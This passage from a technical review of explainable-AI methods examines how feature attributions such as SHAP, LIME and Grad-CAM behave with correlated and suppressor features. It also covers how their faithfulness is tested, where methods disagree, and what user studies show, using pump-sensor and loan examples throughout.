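*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives conditions under which different notions of relevance agree. The features the output depends on are the same as those that add information to all the others if, among other conditions, the model reproduces every outcome exactly and no feature is determined by the rest. Pump data are unlikely to meet these conditions, because two pumps with identical readings can have different outcomes and sensors on the same machine carry overlapping information.

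If someone assigns a feature's values at random, the feature's association with the outcome matches its effect on the outcome. If the technicians clamped their second probes onto randomly chosen pumps, the probes would no longer be associated with failure, because they do not affect it.

It is easy to mistake a claim about a model's predictions for a claim about the outcome itself. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes this mistake in business research, where authors compute how a model's prediction varies with a feature and then write as if the outcome varied the same way. At the plant, this would turn "high vibration raises the predicted risk" into "high vibration raises the risk".

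### Two sensors with the same reading

Suppose a model reads a single sensor, T, and outputs its value, which is 1 for a hot bearing and 0 for a normal one. Both values are equally common. A second sensor, D, sits next to the first and always shows the same value as T, but the model does not read it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a case like this to show that Shapley values depend on how the calculation fills in a missing reading.

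The output for a hot bearing is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the sensors is 0.5. When D is known and T is missing, the calculation can draw T from all the pumps, which breaks the correlation between the sensors, or only from pumps with the same value of D, which keeps it.

| Known readings | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation kept |
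|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T only | 1 | 1 |
| D only | 0.5 | 1 |
| T and D | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of T** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Shapley value of D** | **0** | **0.25** |

If the correlation is broken, adding D never changes the expected output, so D's attribution is 0. When the correlation is kept, whichever sensor is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes 0, so averaging over both orders gives each sensor 0.25.

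Disconnecting D would not change any prediction, so the score of 0.25 is not evidence that the model depends on D. The score of 0 does not mean that D is useless, because if T broke, the plant could connect the model to D instead and get equally good predictions.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the calculation should break the correlation. They distinguish a physical object's property from the number that enters the program. A hot bearing heats both sensors, but only the number from T determines the program's output. One can find out how an input affects the output by changing it and leaving the other inputs alone, without knowing why they are correlated. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP to keep the correlation and broke it only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider this approximation the right calculation and warn against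 "improving" it.

The main objection is that breaking the correlation creates cases that never occur, such as a hot reading from T and a cold one from D at the same time. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection for applications in risk management, arguing that highly correlated features then get implausibly large scores.

The formula 6T − 5D produces such scores for the two sensors. It gives the same output as T for every pump in the data, because the sensors always agree. With the correlation broken, a hot bearing gets scores of 3 for T and −2.5 for D, although there is only 0.5 to divide. These scores are accurate, though they look absurd, and they are useful because they show how heavily the formula relies on each sensor. If D failed and read 0, the output would jump from 1 to 6. With the correlation kept, each sensor would get 0.25 as before, and the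 scores would not reveal this danger.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that whether to break or keep the correlation between features depends on the purpose of the scores. Breaking it makes the scores true to the model, and keeping it makes them true to the data. A rejected loan applicant needs scores that are true to the model, because the lender's model made the decision. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lending platform. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from scores computed with the correlation broken.

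That result was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a linear formula changes the output by exactly the feature's Shapley value, computed with the correlation broken. The experiment confirms that these scores describe the model. It doesn't show that an applicant who made the changes would be less likely to default.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the opposite case with gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. Scores that preserved the correlations between genes recovered more of the 40, because they also assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment would prefer these scores, since the particular model does not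 matter to them.

In another example, a model of mortality did not include body mass index (BMI), but an explanation that kept the correlation between BMI and the model's inputs still gave BMI credit. Such scores could alert a lender that a model without age as an input still reflects age indirectly, although an ordinary correlation check might reveal the same thing. They would be a poor basis for the reasons in a refusal notice, which must be factors the lender actually scored.

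Neither choice establishes stability, and scores computed with the correlation kept do not take account of why two features are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that does, by calculating how the other features would change if someone set the known ones by hand. If a hot bearing heats both sensors, setting D by hand has no effect on T, so T gets 0.5 and D gets 0. Suppose instead that D is the position of a cooling valve, and that closing the valve always makes the bearing hot. Setting D now changes T, and each gets 0.25. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the plant could tell which one applies.

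### A feature that corrects another

In a second example, a thermometer on the pump housing shows the heating from the bearing plus the ambient temperature of the hall. The bearing's heating is the target, and a separate sensor measures the hall. The model subtracts one reading from the other:

estimated heating = thermometer − ambient

On average, the bearing adds 10 °C and the hall is at 20 °C, so the thermometer shows 30 °C. One summer day the hall is at 30 °C and a worn bearing adds 15 °C, so the thermometer shows 45 °C. The model's estimate is 15, which is 5 above average. With the correlation broken, the Shapley values are:

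thermometer: 1 × (45 − 30) = +15

ambient: −1 × (30 − 20) = −10

The ambient temperature is independent of the bearing's heating, so it cannot predict the heating on its own. It is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. If the heating has a standard deviation of 3 °C and the ambient temperature has a standard deviation of 8 °C, the bearing's thermometer alone accounts for only 12% of the variation in heating, while both readings together account for all of it.

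The +15 includes 10 degrees that come from the hall, which the −10 subtracts. An engineer could easily misread the +15 as meaning that this bearing is running 15 degrees hotter than usual, and the −10 as meaning that warm weather protects bearings.

Keeping the correlation does not solve the problem. If the heating and the hall temperature are normally distributed, the scores become about +3.4 for the thermometer and +1.6 for ambient, which now seems to raise the prediction instead of lowering it. Its sign changes because, from a thermometer reading of 45 °C alone, we would expect the hall to be at about 33 °C. The hall is at 30 °C, so more of the heat must come from the bearing.

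Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise blood glucose, but in the example breakfast is unrelated to having the disease. Shapley values that keep the correlation between features still count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because the breakfast could also explain the high glucose. In a second simulation, a high BMI appeared to lower the risk of diabetes, although a high BMI considered alone was associated with a higher risk.

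The cc-Shapley method gives breakfast a score of zero and credits its usefulness to glucose. It does this by calculating what would happen if someone set the other features by hand, rather than observing them. Someone has to supply the calculation with a diagram of what affects what, and the number of models to train grows rapidly with the number of features. These models predict the disease directly, so the scores describe the disease, not a model that a company already has and wants to check.

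### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, base a general criticism of feature attribution on suppressor variables. They define the statistical association property, which a method has if a non-zero score always indicates that the feature is associated with the target:

score of xⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ is not independent of y

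Many popular methods lack this property, including gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, counterfactual explanations, permutation importance, and SHAP, whether or not the version used preserves the correlation between features.

The proof comes largely from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies a classification problem with two features. One contains the signal plus noise, and the other contains only noise that is correlated with the first feature's noise. The best possible classifier gives the second feature −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the first, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. If c is 0.8, s₁ is 3 and s₂ is 1, the feature without any signal gets 2.4 times as much weight as the informative one, with the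 opposite sign. Someone who checks only the top-ranked features can therefore still mistake a feature without signal for an informative one.

Permutation importance has the same problem in the thermometer example. Shuffling the thermometer readings raises the average squared error by 146, and shuffling the ambient readings raises it by 128, so the two sensors look almost equally important.

A few methods did give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, the M-plot, averages the model's predictions over all cases with the same value of a feature. In the thermometer example, this average is 10 at every ambient temperature, because the thermometer reading rises with the hall temperature and the subtraction cancels the change. All the methods that gave a score of zero use the correlations in the training data, which can't be seen from the model alone.

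According to Haufe and colleagues, attributions to suppressors can lead an expert to reject a good model. A maintenance engineer knows that weather does not wear out bearings. If ambient temperature is second on the list, the engineer may suspect a Clever Hans effect and ask the data scientist to remove that feature, which would leave a much weaker model that uses only the thermometer. Their own example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, the model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

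A protected attribute, such as an applicant's age, can likewise get a high score because the model penalises older people or because it adjusts another feature for age. The score does not show which, and the law may restrict the use of age in either case.

*Statistics and explainability* (Ghidini, 2024) proposes defining each score as a statistical quantity and reporting its uncertainty. That would help with scores that change from run to run, but the figure of 128 for ambient temperature is exact, and an engineer could still misread it.

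An experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, shows why a suppressor and a spurious feature call for different responses. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the photographs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, which made it a spurious feature. In the other, half of each had it, so it could not help to identify the animal, but a model could learn to correct for it. These are the AUROC scores on three kinds of test images:

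| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: on half of each | Test: no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| On half of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |

The first model lost up to 13 percentage points when the watermark no longer indicated a dog, while the second did about equally well everywhere. But all five attribution methods in the study highlighted the watermark for both models, so a team with only the heatmaps could not have known which model to reject.

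### What the scores get right

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the inputs of a program from the world outside it, which suggests a reply to this criticism. The model does subtract the ambient reading, so −10 correctly describes the formula. If the ambient sensor failed and read 0, the estimate for the pump would jump from 15 to 45 and probably cause a false alarm. An engineer deciding which sensors need a backup should know this, and a score of zero for ambient would be misleading.

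Haufe and colleagues partly agree. They write that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses, which a developer needs to know to drop the others. But they object that identifying these features does not show how or why the model uses them, which a doctor or regulator may need to know.

It is also unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature in such cases. If the hall warms by ten degrees, both readings rise and the estimate stays the same. The model therefore depends on the ambient reading but does not respond to the ambient temperature. A counterfactual explanation can make the two easy to confuse. The smallest change that lowers the estimate from 15 to 10 is to reduce the thermometer reading by 2.5 degrees and raise the ambient reading by 2.5. This is correct for the formula, but a technician who heated the hall to lower the estimate would raise both readings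 and leave it unchanged.

The criticism therefore shows that a non-zero score is not evidence that a feature is associated with the target, let alone that the association is stable. It does not show that the score misdescribes the model. The reply supports the scores only as a description of the model, so it does not justify approving a model because its top features are the ones experts expected, or rejecting one because they are not.

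The statistical association property is also too strict for some purposes. In the valve example, neither the valve nor the motor is associated with faults on its own, but together they identify every fault. A method with this property would have to give both a score of zero. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that considering features one at a time misses such interactions.

According to Haufe and colleagues, interpretable models have the same problem, because the weights in a simple formula can be misread in the same way. But a short formula has one advantage over a list of scores, which is that an engineer who sees "thermometer − ambient" and knows where the two sensors are will probably recognise the subtraction as a correction at once.

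### An attempt to remove the false credit

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, developed a method called PatternLocal to reduce the credit that suppressors receive. It first approximates the model around one case with a linear formula, as LIME does. It then applies this formula to real training cases near the one in question and measures how each feature varies with the formula's output:

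score of feature j = covariance(xⱼ, output) / (variance(output) + λ)

The covariance is positive if the feature and the output tend to rise together and zero if there is no linear relation between them. The number λ keeps the result stable when there are few cases. In the thermometer example, with λ = 0, the thermometer scores 1 and ambient scores 0, because the model's output does not vary with the hall's temperature.

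The tests of PatternLocal used artificial images in which simple block shapes determined the correct answer. Smoothing the background noise made neighbouring pixels correlated, so pixels outside the shapes could act as suppressors. PatternLocal attributed clearly more importance to the shapes than the other explanation methods did when the answer depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated. But when the shapes moved in front of smoothed noise, it did no better than simple edge-detection filters, which do not use the model, and sometimes did worse. On brain scans with artificial lesions, where edges were less clear, PatternLocal did better in the examples.

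For each method, the researchers chose the settings that brought its heatmaps closest to the known correct answers on a separate set of images, but a factory has no such answers for its own data. The method also requires enough similar training cases and aligned images. Alignment may be realistic for a fixed inspection camera but not for photographs taken by hand. Gjølbye and colleagues advise treating the heatmaps as suggestive.

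PatternLocal can also give credit to a feature that the model does not use. For the two identical temperature sensors, its formula gives T and D the same score because D varies with the output exactly as T does, even though the model never uses D.

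## Do explanations describe the model correctly?

A feature attribution may mislead people about pumps or loans and still describe the model correctly, but that needs checking too.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Researchers often confuse the two. Suppose the pump model raises an alarm only because a pump has a second temperature probe. The explanation "strong vibration and a hot bearing" would be plausible but false, while "a second probe is present" would be faithful, though a maintenance engineer might take it for a software error. An expert may also reject a faithful explanation because it ranks a suppressor variable high.

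Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons that the model did not use to make it.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging whether it looks sensible because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, although the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model made its predictions.

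They also think it is unproductive to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation is shorter than the model, so it loses information, and somebody will always find an input for which it is wrong. A company needs to know whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or group of inputs. Researchers have developed several ways to measure this, each with its own weaknesses.

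### Replacing the model with a random one

If an explanation depends on the model, it should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this idea to test heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Heatmaps for that network should differ from those for a network trained on the correct labels.

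Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. This method passes gradients back through the network and sets negative values to zero at every unit. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. In a factory, such a heatmap could trace a scratch whether or not the inspection model had responded to it.

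After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients picture, but the signs of the scores had changed. Their rank correlation with the original scores had fallen to about zero almost at once. Someone comparing the pictures by eye could have missed these changes. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that, on images, every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomised weights.

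Two replies weakened the case against Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that most of the test images contained a single object. An untrained network may respond mainly to that object, which a correct heatmap should also show, so similar heatmaps from trained and untrained networks do not prove that the method's heatmaps do not depend on the model. They therefore built tasks for which they knew the right heatmap. In one, each picture combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed, as plain gradients did.

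Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method producing pure noise does extremely well on the test, because two noisy heatmaps have nothing in common. But a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use it, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should be blank in both heatmaps.

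Binder and colleagues also covered parts of the image and measured how the prediction changed. On this measure, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient methods. Binder and colleagues concluded against using the randomisation test to rank methods. That test can still catch a method that ignores the model altogether, provided the team chooses a task on which trained and untrained networks respond to different features of the input.

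### Deleting the inputs with the highest scores

The most common test of faithfulness changes the input but not the model, for example by covering parts of an image. If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should change the prediction quickly.

The small pump model, 0.1 + 0.3T + 0.2V + 0.2TV, gives a hot, strongly vibrating pump a score of 0.8. Suppose one explanation ranks temperature first and another ranks vibration first. Resetting temperature to normal lowers the score to 0.3, and then resetting vibration lowers it to 0.1. In the opposite order, the score falls to 0.4 and then to 0.1. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these falling scores, so lower is better. It is 0.375 with temperature first and 0.425 with vibration first, so the explanation that ranks temperature first does better.

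An insertion test instead starts from an empty input and adds the top-ranked features, and a larger area indicates a better explanation. For texts, Sarpong and Commey report that researchers measure how far the prediction drops when they remove the top words (comprehensiveness) and when they keep only those words (sufficiency).

Like the attributions, these tests need a baseline. Suppose the baseline is another pump that is hot but vibrates weakly. Deleting temperature then changes nothing, and the deletion score is 0.7 with temperature first and 0.5 with vibration first. The other explanation now scores better, although neither the model nor the explanations have changed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on the baseline.

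Deletion can also create unrealistic inputs, as shuffling does, and the prediction may fall for that reason alone. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called Remove and Retrain, which retrains the model without the top features. But this produces a different model. If a plant has two identical temperature sensors and the model uses only one, a retrained model can switch to the other and lose no accuracy. The test would then suggest that the first sensor was unimportant.

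Some tests favour certain methods by design. One checks whether an explanation's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Sarpong and Commey note that methods built to have this property pass trivially, so a good result for SHAP or Integrated Gradients on this test is not evidence of any other property.

### Models with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building the data or the model themselves, so that they know which features matter. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified existing datasets in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* and found several deficiencies in the three kinds of explanation they tested: heatmaps, extracts from a text, and a network's attention weights. Yang (2019) trained models with known differences in a feature's importance in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with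 Relative Feature Importance*, and found that some methods were more likely than others to give too much credit to an unimportant feature.

*AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic data and networks, and compares this to testing a method in a laboratory before using it. It acknowledges that such settings may look primitive beside real ones. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models along with formulas for their correct attributions. Even with these formulas, the correct answer depends on a baseline, so a method that uses another baseline could score lower because it computes something different.

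In real models, researchers can compare a feature's SHAP score with the effect of changing that feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features inside a language model. The correlation between SHAP scores and the size of the effects was 0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the direction of the effects, the correlation was −0.054 for the linear classifier's SHAP scores, no better than chance, and 0.410 for the classifier's own weights. These features are very different from sensor readings, so the results are weak evidence of how SHAP would perform at a pump plant, but they show that the size and direction of a score need separate checks.

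### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot show

Tests of individual methods do not show whether a better formula would solve the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for a whole class of formulas. Their theorem concerns how a model responds to a feature near a given input, such as whether a pump's risk score would change if its vibration were slightly stronger.

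The theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP, in the usual version that breaks the correlation between features, has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. For a model f with a single feature, completeness alone fixes the result:

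attribution = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

This formula contains the output at x and one average, and nothing about what f does just beside x. Suppose a reading z runs from −1 to 1, the pump in question has z = 0, and the baseline is uniform over the whole range:

| Function | Output at 0 | Average over baseline | Attribution | Near 0, the function is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(z) = z | 0 | 0 | 0 | rising |
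| f(z) = −z | 0 | 0 | 0 | falling |
| 1 within 0.5 of zero, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | flat |

For f(z) = z and f(z) = −z, an engineer would be wrong to conclude from the attribution of 0 that the model does not respond to the reading. It would also be wrong to conclude from the flat function's attribution of 0.5 that a slightly lower reading would lower the score.

Changing the function only away from zero can produce any attribution at zero. Suppose f(z) = z between −0.5 and 0.5, stays at −0.5 to the left, and continues to the right as a straight line of slope s. The average is then s/16, so the attribution at zero is −s/16. A slope of −1.6 gives an attribution of 0.1, and a slope of 1.6 gives −0.1.

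Bilodeau and colleagues use the same construction in their proof, under two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input, and the models must be able to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks can do this. Boosted trees produce flat steps, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but a tree with two tests can reproduce the third function in the table exactly.

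It follows that for any two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, there is a model of each kind with the same attribution. A rule that sees only the attribution has to give the same answer for both. Suppose the rule chooses between "no response" and "response". Its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports no response, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly reports a response, each for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

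specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives a total of 1 (0.5 + 0.5), as does always answering "no response" (1 + 0). No rule based on these attributions can guarantee a higher total. A plain gradient has neither the restriction nor a baseline, and it gives the correct answer if the change is small enough.

### How much the worst case matters

The theorem is a worst-case result showing that misleading models exist, but a company cannot use it to determine whether its own model is one of them. Most attribution methods recover a linear model correctly, and a model that is nearly linear over the whole range of the data may cause little trouble. The theorem also assumes that the user sees the attributions for only one input. For f(z) = z, the attributions at 0 and 0.1 are 0 and 0.1, from which the user can calculate the slope. But a user willing to explain several neighbouring inputs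 could compare the model's outputs for them instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at ordinary cases. For a family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, they proved that, given certain baselines, the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the curves. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They checked whether the attributions could predict which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

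SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better, though not reliably. On the images, no method clearly beat guessing.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did poorly partly because the experiments tested a different question from the one these methods answer. Both methods explain the difference between a case and a baseline that may be far away, while the experiments measured small changes near the case. An attribution can correctly explain the difference from the baseline but still be useless for predicting what happens if vibration rises by 5%. The experiments also used neural networks, not boosted trees, and the image experiments tested single pixels, which nobody would inspect one by one.

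Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the result. Shapley values near zero do not, in general, show that a feature has no effect.

### An audit of heatmaps for chip inspection

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested explanations on a factory task that uses wafer maps. A wafer is a disc on which a manufacturer produces many chips, and a wafer map shows which chips failed. The public WM-811K collection contains 811,457 maps. People have labelled 172,950 of them, about 85% as having no defect pattern and the rest as having one of eight patterns, such as a ring or a scratch. The researchers shrank the maps to 64 by 64 pixels and kept all wafers from the same production lot together, in either the training data or the test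 data.

They compared four model families. ResNet18 (with an added attention module) and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny are transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention weights to control how information passes between them. Swin-Tiny also builds a series of increasingly coarse grids, much as a convolutional network does.

Each model got an explanation method that suited its design. For ViT-Tiny this was Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers to estimate how much each patch contributed. The other three got Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues then deleted the highest-scoring pixels step by step, setting them to zero, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. They repeated the test with pixels blurred instead of zeroed, and with a method called RISE in place of the usual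 one. Lower scores are better throughout:

| Model | Usual method | Usual method, zeroed | RISE, zeroed | Usual method, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 0.211 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

The first column of scores averages three training runs and 594 test maps per family, and the other two come from a single run.

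For the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM was no better than deleting pixels in random order. In the run where the researchers compared the two methods, ResNet18 scored 0.486 with Grad-CAM and 0.498 with random order, and DenseNet121 scored 0.544 and 0.508. Viewed without the wafer in the background, ResNet18's heatmaps had nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner for every defect pattern, although both networks' heatmaps looked smooth and reasonable when laid over the wafers. These two networks were also the most accurate of the four, with a balanced accuracy of about 90% against 80% for ViT-Tiny, so a team choosing a model by accuracy would have learned almost nothing from the heatmaps.

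According to Jia and colleagues, an explanation tends to be more faithful if it uses the parts of the model that carry information to the decision. Grad-CAM also works on a coarse grid, which for Swin-Tiny had only 2 × 2 cells, too few to locate a small defect. The coarse grid cannot fully explain Grad-CAM's poor results, because it also scored a poor 0.492 on ViT-Tiny, which has a much finer grid. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers counted only the maps that all four families classified correctly, so ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy does not explain its good score.

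RISE needs no access to the model's internals. It covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the model's predicted probability is high. With RISE, all four models scored about 0.1 on the deletion test, so they did depend on identifiable pixels, which the usual methods had failed to find. However, RISE may have done well partly because it and the deletion test both set pixels to zero.

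Replacing the deleted pixels with blurred values instead of zeros changed the ranking. ResNet18 became the best of the four, and both transformers fell behind both convolutional networks. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves some of the defect visible, which penalises a heatmap that highlights exactly that cluster. They consider zero the more meaningful replacement here because it is the value of the empty background. This argument is reasonable for wafer maps, but zeros in the middle of a wafer also create maps that the factory would never produce.

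The results did not hold for product photographs from the MVTec AD dataset, on which the researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model in a single run. With the usual methods, ResNet18 now had the best deletion score (0.413) and ViT-Tiny the worst (0.770). RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three models tested with both. ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped most with the defects that people had marked in the photographs, so an engineer judging by eye might well have preferred them, even though they were the least faithful of the four.

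Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score is specific to one combination of model, explanation method and way of deleting pixels. A factory therefore cannot assume that a score from a published study applies to its own cameras.

### When two methods disagree

Even without such an audit, a data scientist may notice that two methods explain the same prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the numerical scores of different methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their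 signs.

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Suppose SHAP's top three features for a pump are temperature (+), vibration (+) and pressure (−), while LIME's are vibration (+), temperature (−) and motor current (+). The lists share two of their three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Only vibration appears in both lists with the same sign, so sign agreement is 1/3.

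They applied six explanation methods to data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network with only seven features about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods tended to disagree more on the loan data, which have 20 features, and more about neural networks than about a simple formula. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 over the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when both scored the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared over single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

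Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may use different baselines or answer different questions. Methods with similar formulas can share a weakness, so they may agree and still describe the model incorrectly. People can also deliberately make explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, give misleading results.

To see how people choose between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 participants, about half of them from industry. Participants who saw a disagreement could pick one explanation or answer that it depended. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

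Fourteen participants had, in their own work, encountered explanations that disagreed. Seven relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method; five described no way of resolving the conflict; and two proposed measuring something like faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Later work has tried to reduce the disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of the model's training objective, so that a developer can control how much the methods differ. This may spare a team some confusion, but it changes the model to make the explanations agree, and the team would still have to test whether they are faithful. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on tabular data and found that none was best under all conditions. It recommends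 that software for building models automatically should let users choose the method and show them how accurate each one is, instead of fixing one by convention.

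## Do explanations help people judge a model?

A faithful explanation is useful only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Most faithfulness tests involve no people, so researchers have also run experiments in which participants read explanations and decide whether to trust a model or follow its predictions.

### Snow behind the wolves

One of the most favourable results comes from an experiment with a deliberately bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled a picture "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

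Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the patches that contributed to each prediction, and answered the same questions.

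| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the sample is small, and no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The flaw was also easy to recognise, because snow is obviously not part of a wolf and both mistakes were consistent with the model relying on snow.

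In the same paper, online workers from Mechanical Turk compared the two newsgroup classifiers. The classifier with the lower accuracy on held-out posts did better on new web pages. Each worker saw six posts, with up to six important words per post for each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The test had four versions, with 100 workers each. The words came from either LIME or a simpler method that deletes words until the prediction changes, and the posts were either random or selected to cover the most important words. Workers were good at choosing the better classifier in all four versions, and best with LIME and selected posts. Every version included explanations, so the experiment does not show how well people would have chosen from the posts and predictions alone.

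Workers could also improve the worse classifier. Ten workers each marked words that it should ignore, and the researchers retrained it once for each worker. Five new people then marked words for each of the ten new classifiers, and another round produced 250 classifiers in all. With selected posts, the three rounds took about 11 minutes in total, removed an average of 200 words, and raised accuracy on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of the 200 words.

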